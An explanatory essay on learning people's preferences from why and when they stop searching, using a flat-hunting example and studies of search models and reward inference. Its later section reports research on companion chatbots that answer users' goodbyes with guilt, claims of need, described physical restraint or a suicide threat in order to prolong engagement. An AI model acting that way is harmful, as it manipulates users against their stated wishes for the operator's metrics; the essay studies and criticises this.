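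One way to know why someone stopped is to cause the stop. *Can't Stop* (2026) tested interventions meant to stop people from scrolling through short videos. People took a median of 7 seconds to stop with the baseline intervention, 28 seconds with a touch signal that gradually strengthened, and 56 seconds with a gradual visual intervention. The study also estimated a hazard rate, which is the chance of stopping at each moment for someone who is still scrolling, and measured how long people waited before scrolling again. A learner could use data like these to estimate how people behave after an interruption, although someone who chose to reduce their scrolling may respond differently from someone whose phone rings.

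### Time spent deciding

How long a person takes to decide may show how clear the decision was. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by enough to reach a boundary. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple consequence of this model:

difference in reward = average choice / average decision time

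A choice counts as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and the boundary is set to 1. Suppose the options in one pair differ in reward by 2 and those in another pair by 4. The person picks the better option 98 percent of the time in the first pair and 99.97 percent in the second, so a learner might need hundreds of choices to tell the pairs apart. But the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 in the first pair to 0.25 in the second.

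The same reasoning could apply to the choice between stopping and continuing to search. If the flat hunter signs at once, the flat was probably worth much more to her than another viewing. But people in a hurry also decide quickly, because they settle for less evidence. When the boundary (the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding) is unknown, Sawarni and colleagues can recover only the difference in reward divided by the boundary. If the landlord's deadline halved the evidence she needed, a learner unaware of this would estimate her preference to be twice as strong as it was.

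Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision times, but there is some evidence from real ones. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) found that including decision times improved predictions in an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used data from 42 people choosing between gambles over food. Their model had to predict the choices of people it hadn't trained on, after seeing 16 examples. It was right 63.1 percent of the time without decision times and 70.5 percent with them.

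In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) had less success with response times from people comparing AI-written texts. Some people read faster than others, so the researchers compared each person's times only with that person's other times. They also grouped the texts by length, but the times still didn't help, possibly because they included the work of rating and justifying each choice. A gap in a search log is even harder to interpret, since the person may have been doing something unrelated to the search.

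### Asking the person

Jeon and colleagues suggest that a learner should ask for the type of feedback it expects to reveal most about the reward, allowing for the trouble it causes the person. By that standard, it can be worth asking someone why they stopped. In the invented example, the learner is at 51 percent after the stop. It should move to 82 percent if she truthfully answers that the flat was good enough, and return to 20 percent if she truthfully answers that she was tired.

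Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collected answers of this kind from users of a search engine that shows an AI-written summary above its results. A pop-up asked people to rate the summary from 1 to 5, which produced ratings for 6,589 searches. Those who said they were satisfied or dissatisfied could also give reasons. The researchers point out that someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a web page below the summary may be looking for something the summary left out, or may have become curious about a related topic after reading it. They trained a language model to interpret each action in context before predicting the rating, and it outperformed the methods they compared it with. But people who answer pop-ups may not be typical, so a model trained on their answers could be wrong about everyone else.

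A system can also ask people whether they should stop while they are still going. In *To Stop or Not to Stop* (Zheng and Choe, 2026), 37 people rated whether they should stop or continue as they used their phones. The study covered 5,772 sessions over at least two weeks. The researchers then interviewed 19 of them about times when they had not done what they intended. Sometimes people had stopped soon after saying they should continue, and sometimes they had carried on after saying they should stop. A learner therefore can't assume that everyone who continues thinks another look is worthwhile.

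These participants had agreed to answer up to 16 questions a day, and the researchers paid them for their answers. A letting service would have to be more selective. It could ask only about stops whose likely causes call for different responses.

### Combining stops with other feedback

A learner that also has ratings or comparisons doesn't have to rely so heavily on its interpretation of stops. Metz and colleagues left implicit signals out of their study of six feedback types, but Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, included stops alongside comparisons, demonstrations and ratings. Their stops come from a simulated supervisor watching an agent. The chance that the supervisor steps in at a given moment is

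1 − exp(−λS)

where S is the total amount by which the agent's actions so far have fallen short of the best ones available, with less weight on older mistakes if the designer chooses. The number λ is higher for a less forgiving supervisor. If the record ends without a stop, the learner infers only that the supervisor had not stepped in by then.

In these simulations, adding stops to ratings raised the agent's score in one grid world from 58.8 to 70.6, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about as good as training on the true reward. Adding stops to demonstrations raised it from 95 to 100.

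Baur and colleagues also tested a learner with a wrong assumption about how readily the supervisor would step in. Learning from stops alone, it kept only 35 percent of its original score in one grid world and 22 percent in another. With all four types of feedback, it kept at least 90 percent in both.

But the simulated supervisor stopped the agent only because of its mistakes. In this model, S is 0 for an agent that has made none, so the chance of a stop is 0 too. If a tired supervisor switched off a faultless agent, the learner would have to conclude that the agent had done something wrong. It would wrongly conclude the same about a letting service whose customer stopped searching because she had found a flat she liked. Other feedback might correct such errors, but Baur and colleagues didn't test stops with different causes.

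## Errors that follow from misreading a stop

A learner that interprets every stop the same way will misread many of them. Its interpretation determines the direction of its errors and what it offers the person next.

### Five readings of one log

The flat hunter passed over a flat worth 65, then took one worth 82. Each viewing cost her 2, so her threshold was 80. Suppose her lease ends a year later and she asks the same letting service for another flat. The table shows five conclusions the service might have drawn from her first search.

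| Conclusion | Direction of the error | What the service does next |
|---|---|---|
| The flat she took beats every flat she didn't see | Overrates that flat compared with the unseen ones | Avoids flats like the unseen ones |
| She searched briefly, so she isn't very interested | Underrates how much a better flat matters to her | Sends her few listings |
| She stopped because she was dissatisfied | Underrates the flat she took and others like it | Looks for something as different as possible |
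| Nothing above 82 would please her more | Underrates every better flat | Treats flats worth 83 and 95 as equally good |
| She will stop at about 80 in any market | Threshold too low in a better market, too high in a worse one | Settles too early, or holds out for a flat that doesn't exist |

Her choice shows only that she preferred the second flat to the first. Each unseen flat had an 18 percent chance of beating the second, and the best of ten would be worth about 91 to her on average.

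Stopping after only two viewings is weak evidence that she has little interest. With a threshold of 80, she had a 16 percent chance of stopping at exactly the second flat. If flats mattered twice as much to her, so that their values ran from 0 to 200 and a viewing still cost 2, the chance would be 12 percent. A service that started with equal probabilities for the two levels of interest should raise the probability of the lower one only to 57 percent. People with more at stake search for longer on average (about seven viewings here instead of five), but a single short search may be due to luck.

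If a renter signs the lease at the agent's office and the flat-search service's log shows only that her viewings ended, the service might infer that she was dissatisfied. It would then lower its rating of the flat she chose. A service that treated every ending as a success would make the opposite mistake with people who had given up. Studies of abandoned web searches found many people who had succeeded and many who had given up.

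She stopped because she expected the gain from looking further to be too small to justify the effort. It is a mistake to infer that nothing above 82 would please her more. A flat worth 95 would still be worth 13 more to her, and if the service has already found one, it can show it to her so she doesn't have to search for it.

Her threshold also depends on the market. If she moves to a city where flats are worth between 50 and 100 to her and a viewing still costs 2, her threshold rises to about 86. In a town where they are worth between 0 and 60, it falls to about 45, and a service that waits for a flat worth 80 will never find one. Caplin and colleagues even found that the thresholds they estimated in the laboratory rose with the number of options on the screen, which should have made no difference.

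### Visits that began with an advertisement

In Weitzman's model, the searcher decides what to look at next, so a learner based on the model interprets an early look as a sign of high expectations. But when an advertisement prompts the look, the advertiser has influenced the order. In a study of online clothes shoppers, Ursu and colleagues found that most clicks on advertisements came while people were doing something unrelated to shopping, such as checking email. The shoppers chose whether to click, but not which advertisement appeared or when.

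The researchers therefore modeled two kinds of visit. Shoppers follow Weitzman's rules for visits they start themselves. When an advertisement appears, they click if the site looks better than the best option found so far, even if an unvisited site looks even better. Early in a search, the best option so far is usually poor, so shoppers may click an advertisement for a mediocre site. Advertisements prompted 22 percent of visits in the first tenth of a search and 7 percent in the last tenth.

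Under Weitzman's model, those early visits must mean that shoppers expected a lot from the advertised sites. In three of four clothing categories, the new model's estimates of the value of heavily advertised sites were 18 percent lower on average than Weitzman's, and its estimates of search costs were 15 to 30 percent higher. The bias was reversed for shoes, where shoppers tended to visit advertised sites later, and the new model's estimate of those sites' value was 10 percent higher.

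Nobody knows the true values, so the evidence for the new model is how well it fits the data. Its typical error was 48 percent smaller in predicting searches of heavily advertised sites and 29 percent smaller in predicting purchases from them. The researchers gave it the actual timing of the advertisements, which helped. Weitzman's model would describe the visits correctly if advertisers targeted so well that each advertisement appeared just when the shopper wanted that site most. The researchers considered this possibility, but Weitzman's model fitted the data worst.

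If the flat hunter viewed the first flat because an advertisement popped up in her email, the learner can infer that the flat looked better than her current home, but not that it looked better than the second flat. A brief visit also doesn't necessarily mean that she has little interest in flats. The clothes shoppers looked at fewer products and bought less often when an advertisement had brought them to a site, but many hadn't set out to shop at that moment.

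### Assuming the wrong way of searching

A learner may also be wrong about when the person decides how far to search. The flat hunter's log implied a higher search cost if she had planned her two viewings in advance than if she had decided as she went. Honka and Chintagunta (2013), in *Simultaneous or Sequential?*, found a much larger gap among US drivers shopping for car insurance. Their data included the companies that quoted each driver, the prices, and the driver's choice, but not the order of the quotes. The estimated search cost per quote was $0.73 assuming drivers decided after each quote whether to get another, and $42.09 assuming they chose the companies in advance.

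The prices can be used to test which assumption is better. If drivers decide as they go, they will tend to stop when they get a low quote. Drivers with only one quote should then mostly have a cheap one, and the share of cheaper-than-expected quotes should fall as the number of quotes rises. If drivers choose the companies in advance, the share should stay the same. In the data, it stayed around half. Drivers whose current insurer quoted more than expected for renewal were also not significantly more likely to look elsewhere. The model in which drivers choose in advance fitted better too, so $42 is the more credible figure.

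In the online appendix to the published version of *Simultaneous or Sequential?*, Honka and Chintagunta (2016) prove that this test can distinguish simultaneous from sequential search if every search costs something and some people search more than once. They also show that the test can fail if searching costs some people nothing and others a prohibitive amount. Nobody then reacts to the prices they find, so the share of cheap quotes stays constant even though everyone is searching sequentially.

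Assuming the wrong search method can distort estimates of both search cost and tastes. Honka and Chintagunta simulated 1,000 shoppers with a true search cost of 0.30, then estimated that cost with a model that assumed the wrong method. The estimate was 0.02 when the shoppers had planned their searches in advance and 0.00 when they had decided as they went. In theory, these two mistakes should push the estimate in opposite directions, and they did when the researchers supplied the shoppers' true tastes. When the model also had to estimate tastes, those estimates were wrong too, especially for the importance of price, and both search cost estimates fell almost to zero.

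The simulations also give a reason not to treat a short search as a sign of weak interest. When only the way shoppers searched changed, and their tastes and search costs stayed the same, 64.5 percent of them looked at a different number of companies and 15.7 percent bought from a different one.

The correct model fitted better in all 50 runs, so a learner that fits both models has a good chance of catching the mistake. It may still make smaller mistakes. When search costs differed between companies and averaged 0.30, a model that assumed the right search method but equal costs estimated the average at 0.15 for shoppers who decided as they went and 0.03 for those who chose in advance.

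### Options the person never considered

A learner that assumes a person considered every available option can misread the person's choice as well as their decision to stop. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

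The letting service could make the same mistake about gardens. Suppose neither flat the flat hunter viewed has a garden, but a third flat that she never saw does. That flat would be worth 95 to her if she likes gardens and 75 if she doesn't care about them. The service initially puts the probability that she likes gardens at 50 percent, and uses the Boltzmann formula with β set to 0.1. If it assumes that she considered all three flats, her choice of the second lowers that probability to 26 percent. If it correctly counts only the two flats she saw, the probability stays at 50 percent.

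Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in four simulated grid worlds. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those they had considered, and a robot inferred the person's reward function while wrongly assuming they had considered a different set. The table shows the robot's average regret, which is how much worse it performed than a robot that knew the right set. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

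| Routes the robot assumed | Person had considered the best route | Person had not considered it |
|---|---|---|
| All those the person considered, plus others | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some of those the person considered, plus others | −0.001 | 2.06 |

A learner that assumes the person considered every option does no harm on average if she had seen the best one. Freedman and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the person would make the same choice from a small set as from a larger one, mistaking the small set for the large one has exactly the opposite effect to mistaking the large one for the small one. Either mistake can therefore help or hurt, and their effects cancel out if both mistakes are equally likely.

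People who stop searching early often haven't seen the best option, though. The flat hunter still had ten flats left to see and probably hadn't seen the best one, so the letting service is a case where the mistake does harm.

The worst errors occur when the learner also leaves out options that the person considered. Suppose the flat hunter compares a noisy flat worth 55 with an even noisier one worth 40 from another agency, and takes the first. The service has no record of the noisier flat and assumes that she compared her choice with three quieter flats on its own books, worth 60, 70 and 90. She seems to have chosen the worst flat available, so the service infers that she likes noise. A record of her rejecting the noisier flat would have provided at least some evidence against that conclusion.

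Regret in such cases reached 24.7 in the simulations. But the median was zero for every kind of mistake, so a few trials with very high regret account for the high average. There were only 24 trials of each kind, and the researchers mostly drew the sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

One suggestion is that designers should err towards assuming that the person considered a large set of options, because the learner is then less likely to leave out something they did consider. This advice has a drawback when a service helps someone search for a flat, since the service wrongly counts every unseen flat it adds to the set as rejected. Recording which flats the person viewed would be safer, and the service could ask about any they had seen elsewhere.

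### How accurate the model has to be

No learner will have a perfect model of the person, so it matters whether a roughly correct one is good enough. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that treated these people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

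The learner often did much better when its model included the right type of bias, even if the strength was wrong. The model could even use the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness (planning only a few steps ahead or discounting later rewards too heavily), and the learner could still do better than if it had assumed Boltzmann-rationality.

A rough model can be enough, as the case of fatigue shows. Suppose the flat hunter's first three viewings would take 2, 4 and 6 units of effort, measured on the same scale as a flat's worth. She sees a flat worth 50, then takes one worth 70 because a third viewing isn't worth the effort. A learner that assumes every viewing takes 2 units will infer that the flat she took is worth at least 80. A learner that accounts for fatigue but assumes the viewings take 2, 3 and 4 units will infer at least 72. It underestimates her fatigue by half, but its lower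 limit is only about 2 above the flat's actual worth, instead of 10. The designer therefore has a reason to include fatigue as a separate cause in the stopping formula, even if its size is a guess.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one, but only if the learner has a precise model of the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about the reward, while watching the other removed almost none. All the people in the study were simulated, mostly in very simple environments.

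Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the learner's model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, they could construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every situation, but whose reward function the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

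That person is very contrived, because their behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that the learner happens to have recorded. Hong and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how much two sets of probabilities differ. Halving this divergence halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward changes, and c is the minimum curvature. Roughly, if raising some part of the reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

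A search can easily violate this condition. Suppose the flat hunter has found a flat in the suburbs, and the learner is estimating how much she likes the town centre. If she hates the centre, she will keep looking for something in the country. If she has no strong feelings, she will take the suburban flat. If she loves the centre, she will keep looking for something there. As her liking for the centre rises, the chance that she continues first falls and then rises, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The learner may still do well without it.

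Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which mismatches between a person's assumed and actual behaviour do no harm when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any. A Boltzmann learner can tolerate more. It will infer a reward function that gives the right best behaviour as long as the person's best actions are also the most likely ones, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. If it must also correctly rank all the other ways of behaving,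 it can be wrong only about β.

This protects the learner if the flat hunter usually stops when she should and only occasionally slips, but not if she is wrong about the market. If she underestimates how good the unseen flats might be, stopping may be her most likely action even when she would do better to continue.

Any of the standard models can lead to a seriously wrong inference if it is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future or what their actions lead to. In 2024, Skalse and Abate found that a mistake of any size about either can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance they regard as very large. In 2023, they had presumed that a nearly correct assumption about either would lead to nearly the right behaviour. In a search, an action leads mainly to another option, whose value is unknown and hard for the learner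 to estimate.

They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward, because two reward functions can be numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose two flats differ only in noise, and the flat hunter gives quiet a weight of 0.01. A learner that estimates −0.01 is off by only 0.02, but it will recommend the noisier flat.

Skalse and Abate's results allow for almost any reward function, including very strange ones. A letting service can reasonably assume that the flat hunter cares about a few things such as rent, size and noise, and that assumption may rule out the cases that cause the largest errors. The assumption helps only if it doesn't also rule out what she actually wants. The service can also use evidence from outside her search. In the 2026 simulations by Baur and colleagues, adding ratings, comparisons and demonstrations largely protected the learner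 from the effects of a wrong assumption about stops.

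## When the system's own behaviour changes the stops it learns from

A letting service that learns from the flat hunter's stops also decides which flats she sees, in what order, and how hard it is to see another. If it scores some stops as good and acts to get more of them, it will soon be learning from stops it helped to cause.

Suppose the service has two flats, worth 82 and 95 to every customer, and each customer takes the first flat they see that is worth at least 80. By chance, the service shows the first customer the flat worth 82 first, and the customer takes it. The service counts this as a success for that flat and shows it first to the next customer, who takes it too. After a hundred customers, the service has a hundred successes for the flat worth 82 and no evidence about the one worth 95.

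### When leaving counts as failure

Suppose the service treats every viewing as a sign of interest and the end of a search as a loss of interest. It has one flat worth 95 to the flat hunter and four worth less than 80. If it shows her the best flat first, she stops after one viewing. If it shows her that flat last, she makes five viewings and ends up with the same flat, but her search costs are 8 higher. A system trained to maximise viewings would learn to use the second order, even if nobody at the company meant to waste her time.

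Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, has published a method that scores stops in this way. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled the chatbot's last reply before a user left as not engaging, and the earlier replies as engaging. They trained a reward model on these labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies at a time, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers planned to keep retraining both models on new conversations, so the reward model would have learned from stops that its own choice of replies had influenced.

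Another label was based on the "retry" button, which users press to get a different reply. The table shows how each reward model changed the results over 30 days, compared with using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

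Treating a stop as a failure lengthened conversations the most, but the retry label did about twice as much to bring people back. Some stops probably had little to do with the replies, since conversations became 3 percent shorter when Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay.

A companion app can also delay a stop the user has already announced. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors studied this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In the audit that opens the October 2025 version, the researchers used a language model to simulate users of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two people classified them.

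In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were emotionally manipulative, from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed to need the user, or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies. (The reported share differs between versions of the paper. Even this one has "nearly half" in its closing discussion, but its counts come to 374 of 1,000.)

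The abstract mentions four experiments, but the paper describes the audit and three experiments. In one, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. The paper reports this increase as up to 14-fold.

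Those messages are poor evidence that people wanted to stay. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many seemed to be replying out of politeness. A learner that rewarded longer conversations would have counted these conversations as successes.

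Another experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional company's app and rated their reactions out of 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the chatbot claimed to need the user, and 74 after it described restraining them. These two replies also made people more inclined to criticise the company publicly and to hold it legally liable. The "one more thing" reply did not differ significantly from the neutral reply on any of these ratings.

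So the tactic that held people longest did the company no measurable harm, at least judging by what people said about an app they weren't using. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. Participants did, however, rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

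The study shows how the apps behave, but not that misreading users' stops caused that behaviour. De Freitas and his co-authors leave open whether it comes from training, developers' instructions or something else. Chai's published method penalised the last reply before a user left, yet Chai had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five apps. Chai may also have changed its method between 2023 and the audit.

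For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers connect such behaviour to the companies' profit motive, which is plausible, but we can't learn from users' accounts how a company trained its chatbot.

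### Session length and return visits as targets

Designers of recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Pinterest and Spotify, face a similar choice about what to optimise. Companies can measure the length of a visit immediately. Return visits may be a better measure of whether people found the service worthwhile, but they take longer to observe and are hard to trace to any one recommendation.

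Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for early signs that Pinterest users would return. After visits of more than five minutes, people typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner than after shorter visits. Keen users may both stay longer and return sooner, so this doesn't show that lengthening a visit brings someone back. The researchers therefore ran live experiments. When they rewarded recommendations that led to further activity, such as downloads, the number of weekly users rose by about 0.1 percent.

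The same team tried penalising images that people opened for less than a second without doing anything further. Overall results on the home page improved, but less active users began to return less often. A cut-off of half a second worked better for those users, and with separate cut-offs for the two groups, the trend in return visits was positive for both. The company had been misreading brief looks from its less active users, and the mistake was not visible in the average for all users.

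Other systems use people's return as the training target. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes training Pinterest's recommendations to favour images that people would save and come back to. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that predicts how many days out of the next 60 someone will return to a recommended podcast, album or playlist.

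Longer visits and more frequent ones don't always go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users of the chatbot Zo who had very long conversations had fewer of them. Return visits are also ambiguous. Users might return often to a companion chatbot that makes them feel guilty for staying away, or to a letting service that fails to find its users flats.

### When stopping counts as success

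A service that scores a signed lease as a success, and a quick one as a bigger success, can improve its score by making further search tiresome. Suppose it withdraws its online booking system, which raises the flat hunter's cost per viewing from 2 to 8. Her threshold falls from 80 to 60, and she now needs 2.5 viewings on average instead of 5. The flat she takes is worth 80 to her on average instead of 90, or 60 instead of 80 after search costs.

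The service's records would show customers deciding twice as fast. If the service still assumed that a viewing costs 2, it would infer that every flat they took was worth at least 80 to them. It would overrate those flats by 10 on average because of a change it had made itself.

Hurrying people can also do harm if they are still finding out what they want. Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025) studied this in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, using seven months of clicks from people shopping for smartphones on a Central Asian website. The site had no shopping basket, and its checkout page contained no new information about the phone or its price. Paying usually took less than 30 seconds. Yet in 59 percent of checkouts, the shopper went back to look at other phones or left without paying.

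Such a checkout is a provisional stop. People brought cheaper phones to checkout with each attempt, even among shoppers who had viewed all of those phones before their first checkout. Memory and storage showed no similar trend. Klein and colleagues conclude that being about to pay makes people realise how much they care about price.

In their model, the shopper searches by Weitzman's rules, using a belief about her own price sensitivity that may be wrong. At the checkout she receives a noisy signal of her true sensitivity, revises the belief, and then pays, searches again or leaves. The model's estimates imply that shoppers start out underestimating their price sensitivity by about 29 percent and still underestimate it by 19 percent after two checkouts. A standard search model that ignored the abandoned checkouts made demand look less sensitive to price. It predicted that a 1 percent price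 rise would cut a phone's sales by about 1.4 percent, compared with about 2 percent in the new model.

Learning about price can't explain every abandoned checkout. The researchers also had to let the appeal of leaving grow during the search. Without that, the model predicted that 7 percent of shoppers would leave after a second checkout, but about 24 percent did. Some may have found a better price on another site.

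Klein and colleagues then simulated a one-click button that skips the checkout page. Sellers' revenue rose by 8 to 14 percent, depending on how often shoppers used the button. The average buyer's utility fell by 5 to 9 percent, because some people who would have bought a phone anyway settled on one too soon. The total utility of all shoppers rose by 3 to 5 percent, because fewer left with nothing. But the simulation gives leaving a value of zero, so it records a gain even when the button keeps someone from buying a better phone elsewhere. Shoppers also spent much less effort searching, but the researchers couldn't put that saving on the same scale as utility, so they leave the overall effect on welfare open.

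A learner that scored purchases as successes would register only an improvement. If it then inferred people's tastes from the one-click purchases, it would be learning from people who didn't yet know how much they minded the price, and would recommend phones that were too expensive for them.

### Ways to break the loop

The service with the 82 and the 95 could show flats in random order to some of its customers. It would discover that people take whichever they see first, so the hundred successes were due to the order. It still wouldn't learn that these satisficers would prefer the 95. Once the service has some idea which flat is better, random order also leaves some customers worse off. If it randomises for one customer in ten, half of those will see the 82 first and lose 13, an average of 0.65 across all customers. People may also need time to notice that the order has changed, as Fong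 and colleagues found, so early results from the experiment can be misleading.

When the flat hunter chooses the flat worth 82, the service could get a direct comparison by offering her a video tour of another flat, picked at random. If she watches and switches, the service learns that she prefers the new one. If she declines a tour that would take almost no effort, the effort of another viewing was probably not why she stopped. A tour that took no effort would gain her about 1.6 on average. If watching takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2, and she agrees only out of politeness, she ends up about 0.4 worse off on average.

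This remedy looks uncomfortably like the chatbot's "one more thing", so the service should state exactly what it is offering, make the offer once, and hold the 82 for her while she decides. It also shouldn't count her agreement to watch as a success, or it will learn to make the offer harder to refuse.

Asking people why they stopped takes a moment of their time, but the service needn't ask everyone. With answers from 400 randomly chosen customers, it could estimate the share who stopped from fatigue to within about 5 percentage points. But a larger sample won't correct the bias if annoyed customers don't answer or polite ones don't complain. Chai asked users to rate 5 percent of its chatbot's replies, and 84 percent of the ratings were the maximum four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings barely lengthened conversations, while one trained to avoid the lowest rating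 lengthened them more.

Later regret or a return to searching can show whether a stop lasted. The service might ask the flat hunter after three months whether she would take the same flat again. Her answer would reflect things she couldn't have known at the viewing, such as the neighbours, but she can't regret missing a flat she never saw. The service would need to show flats in random order or offer her an extra one to learn whether she would have preferred a flat she hadn't seen.

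Waiting also has a downside for users. To measure return after 30 days, Irvine and colleagues had to keep at least 10,000 new users on each version of the chatbot for the whole month, including the version that turned out worse. A pause before a final commitment provides evidence sooner. The smartphone site's checkout page revealed changes of mind within minutes, but a pause can also let people lose interest in something they would have been glad to have.

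A designer can also restrict what the system does when a user leaves, without knowing why the user is leaving. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a language model check conversations for cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, and invitations to return that are unrelated to a task. It makes an exception for users who asked for that kind of companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that companion chatbots for teenagers let conversations end naturally, without displaying jealousy or distress. According to Karpas, most chatbot bills in US states instead require reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

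Rules against particular tactics have very little downside for users, but they work only on tactics someone has thought to list. A check for guilt and cliffhangers would miss a letting service that used neither but deliberately saved its best flat for last.
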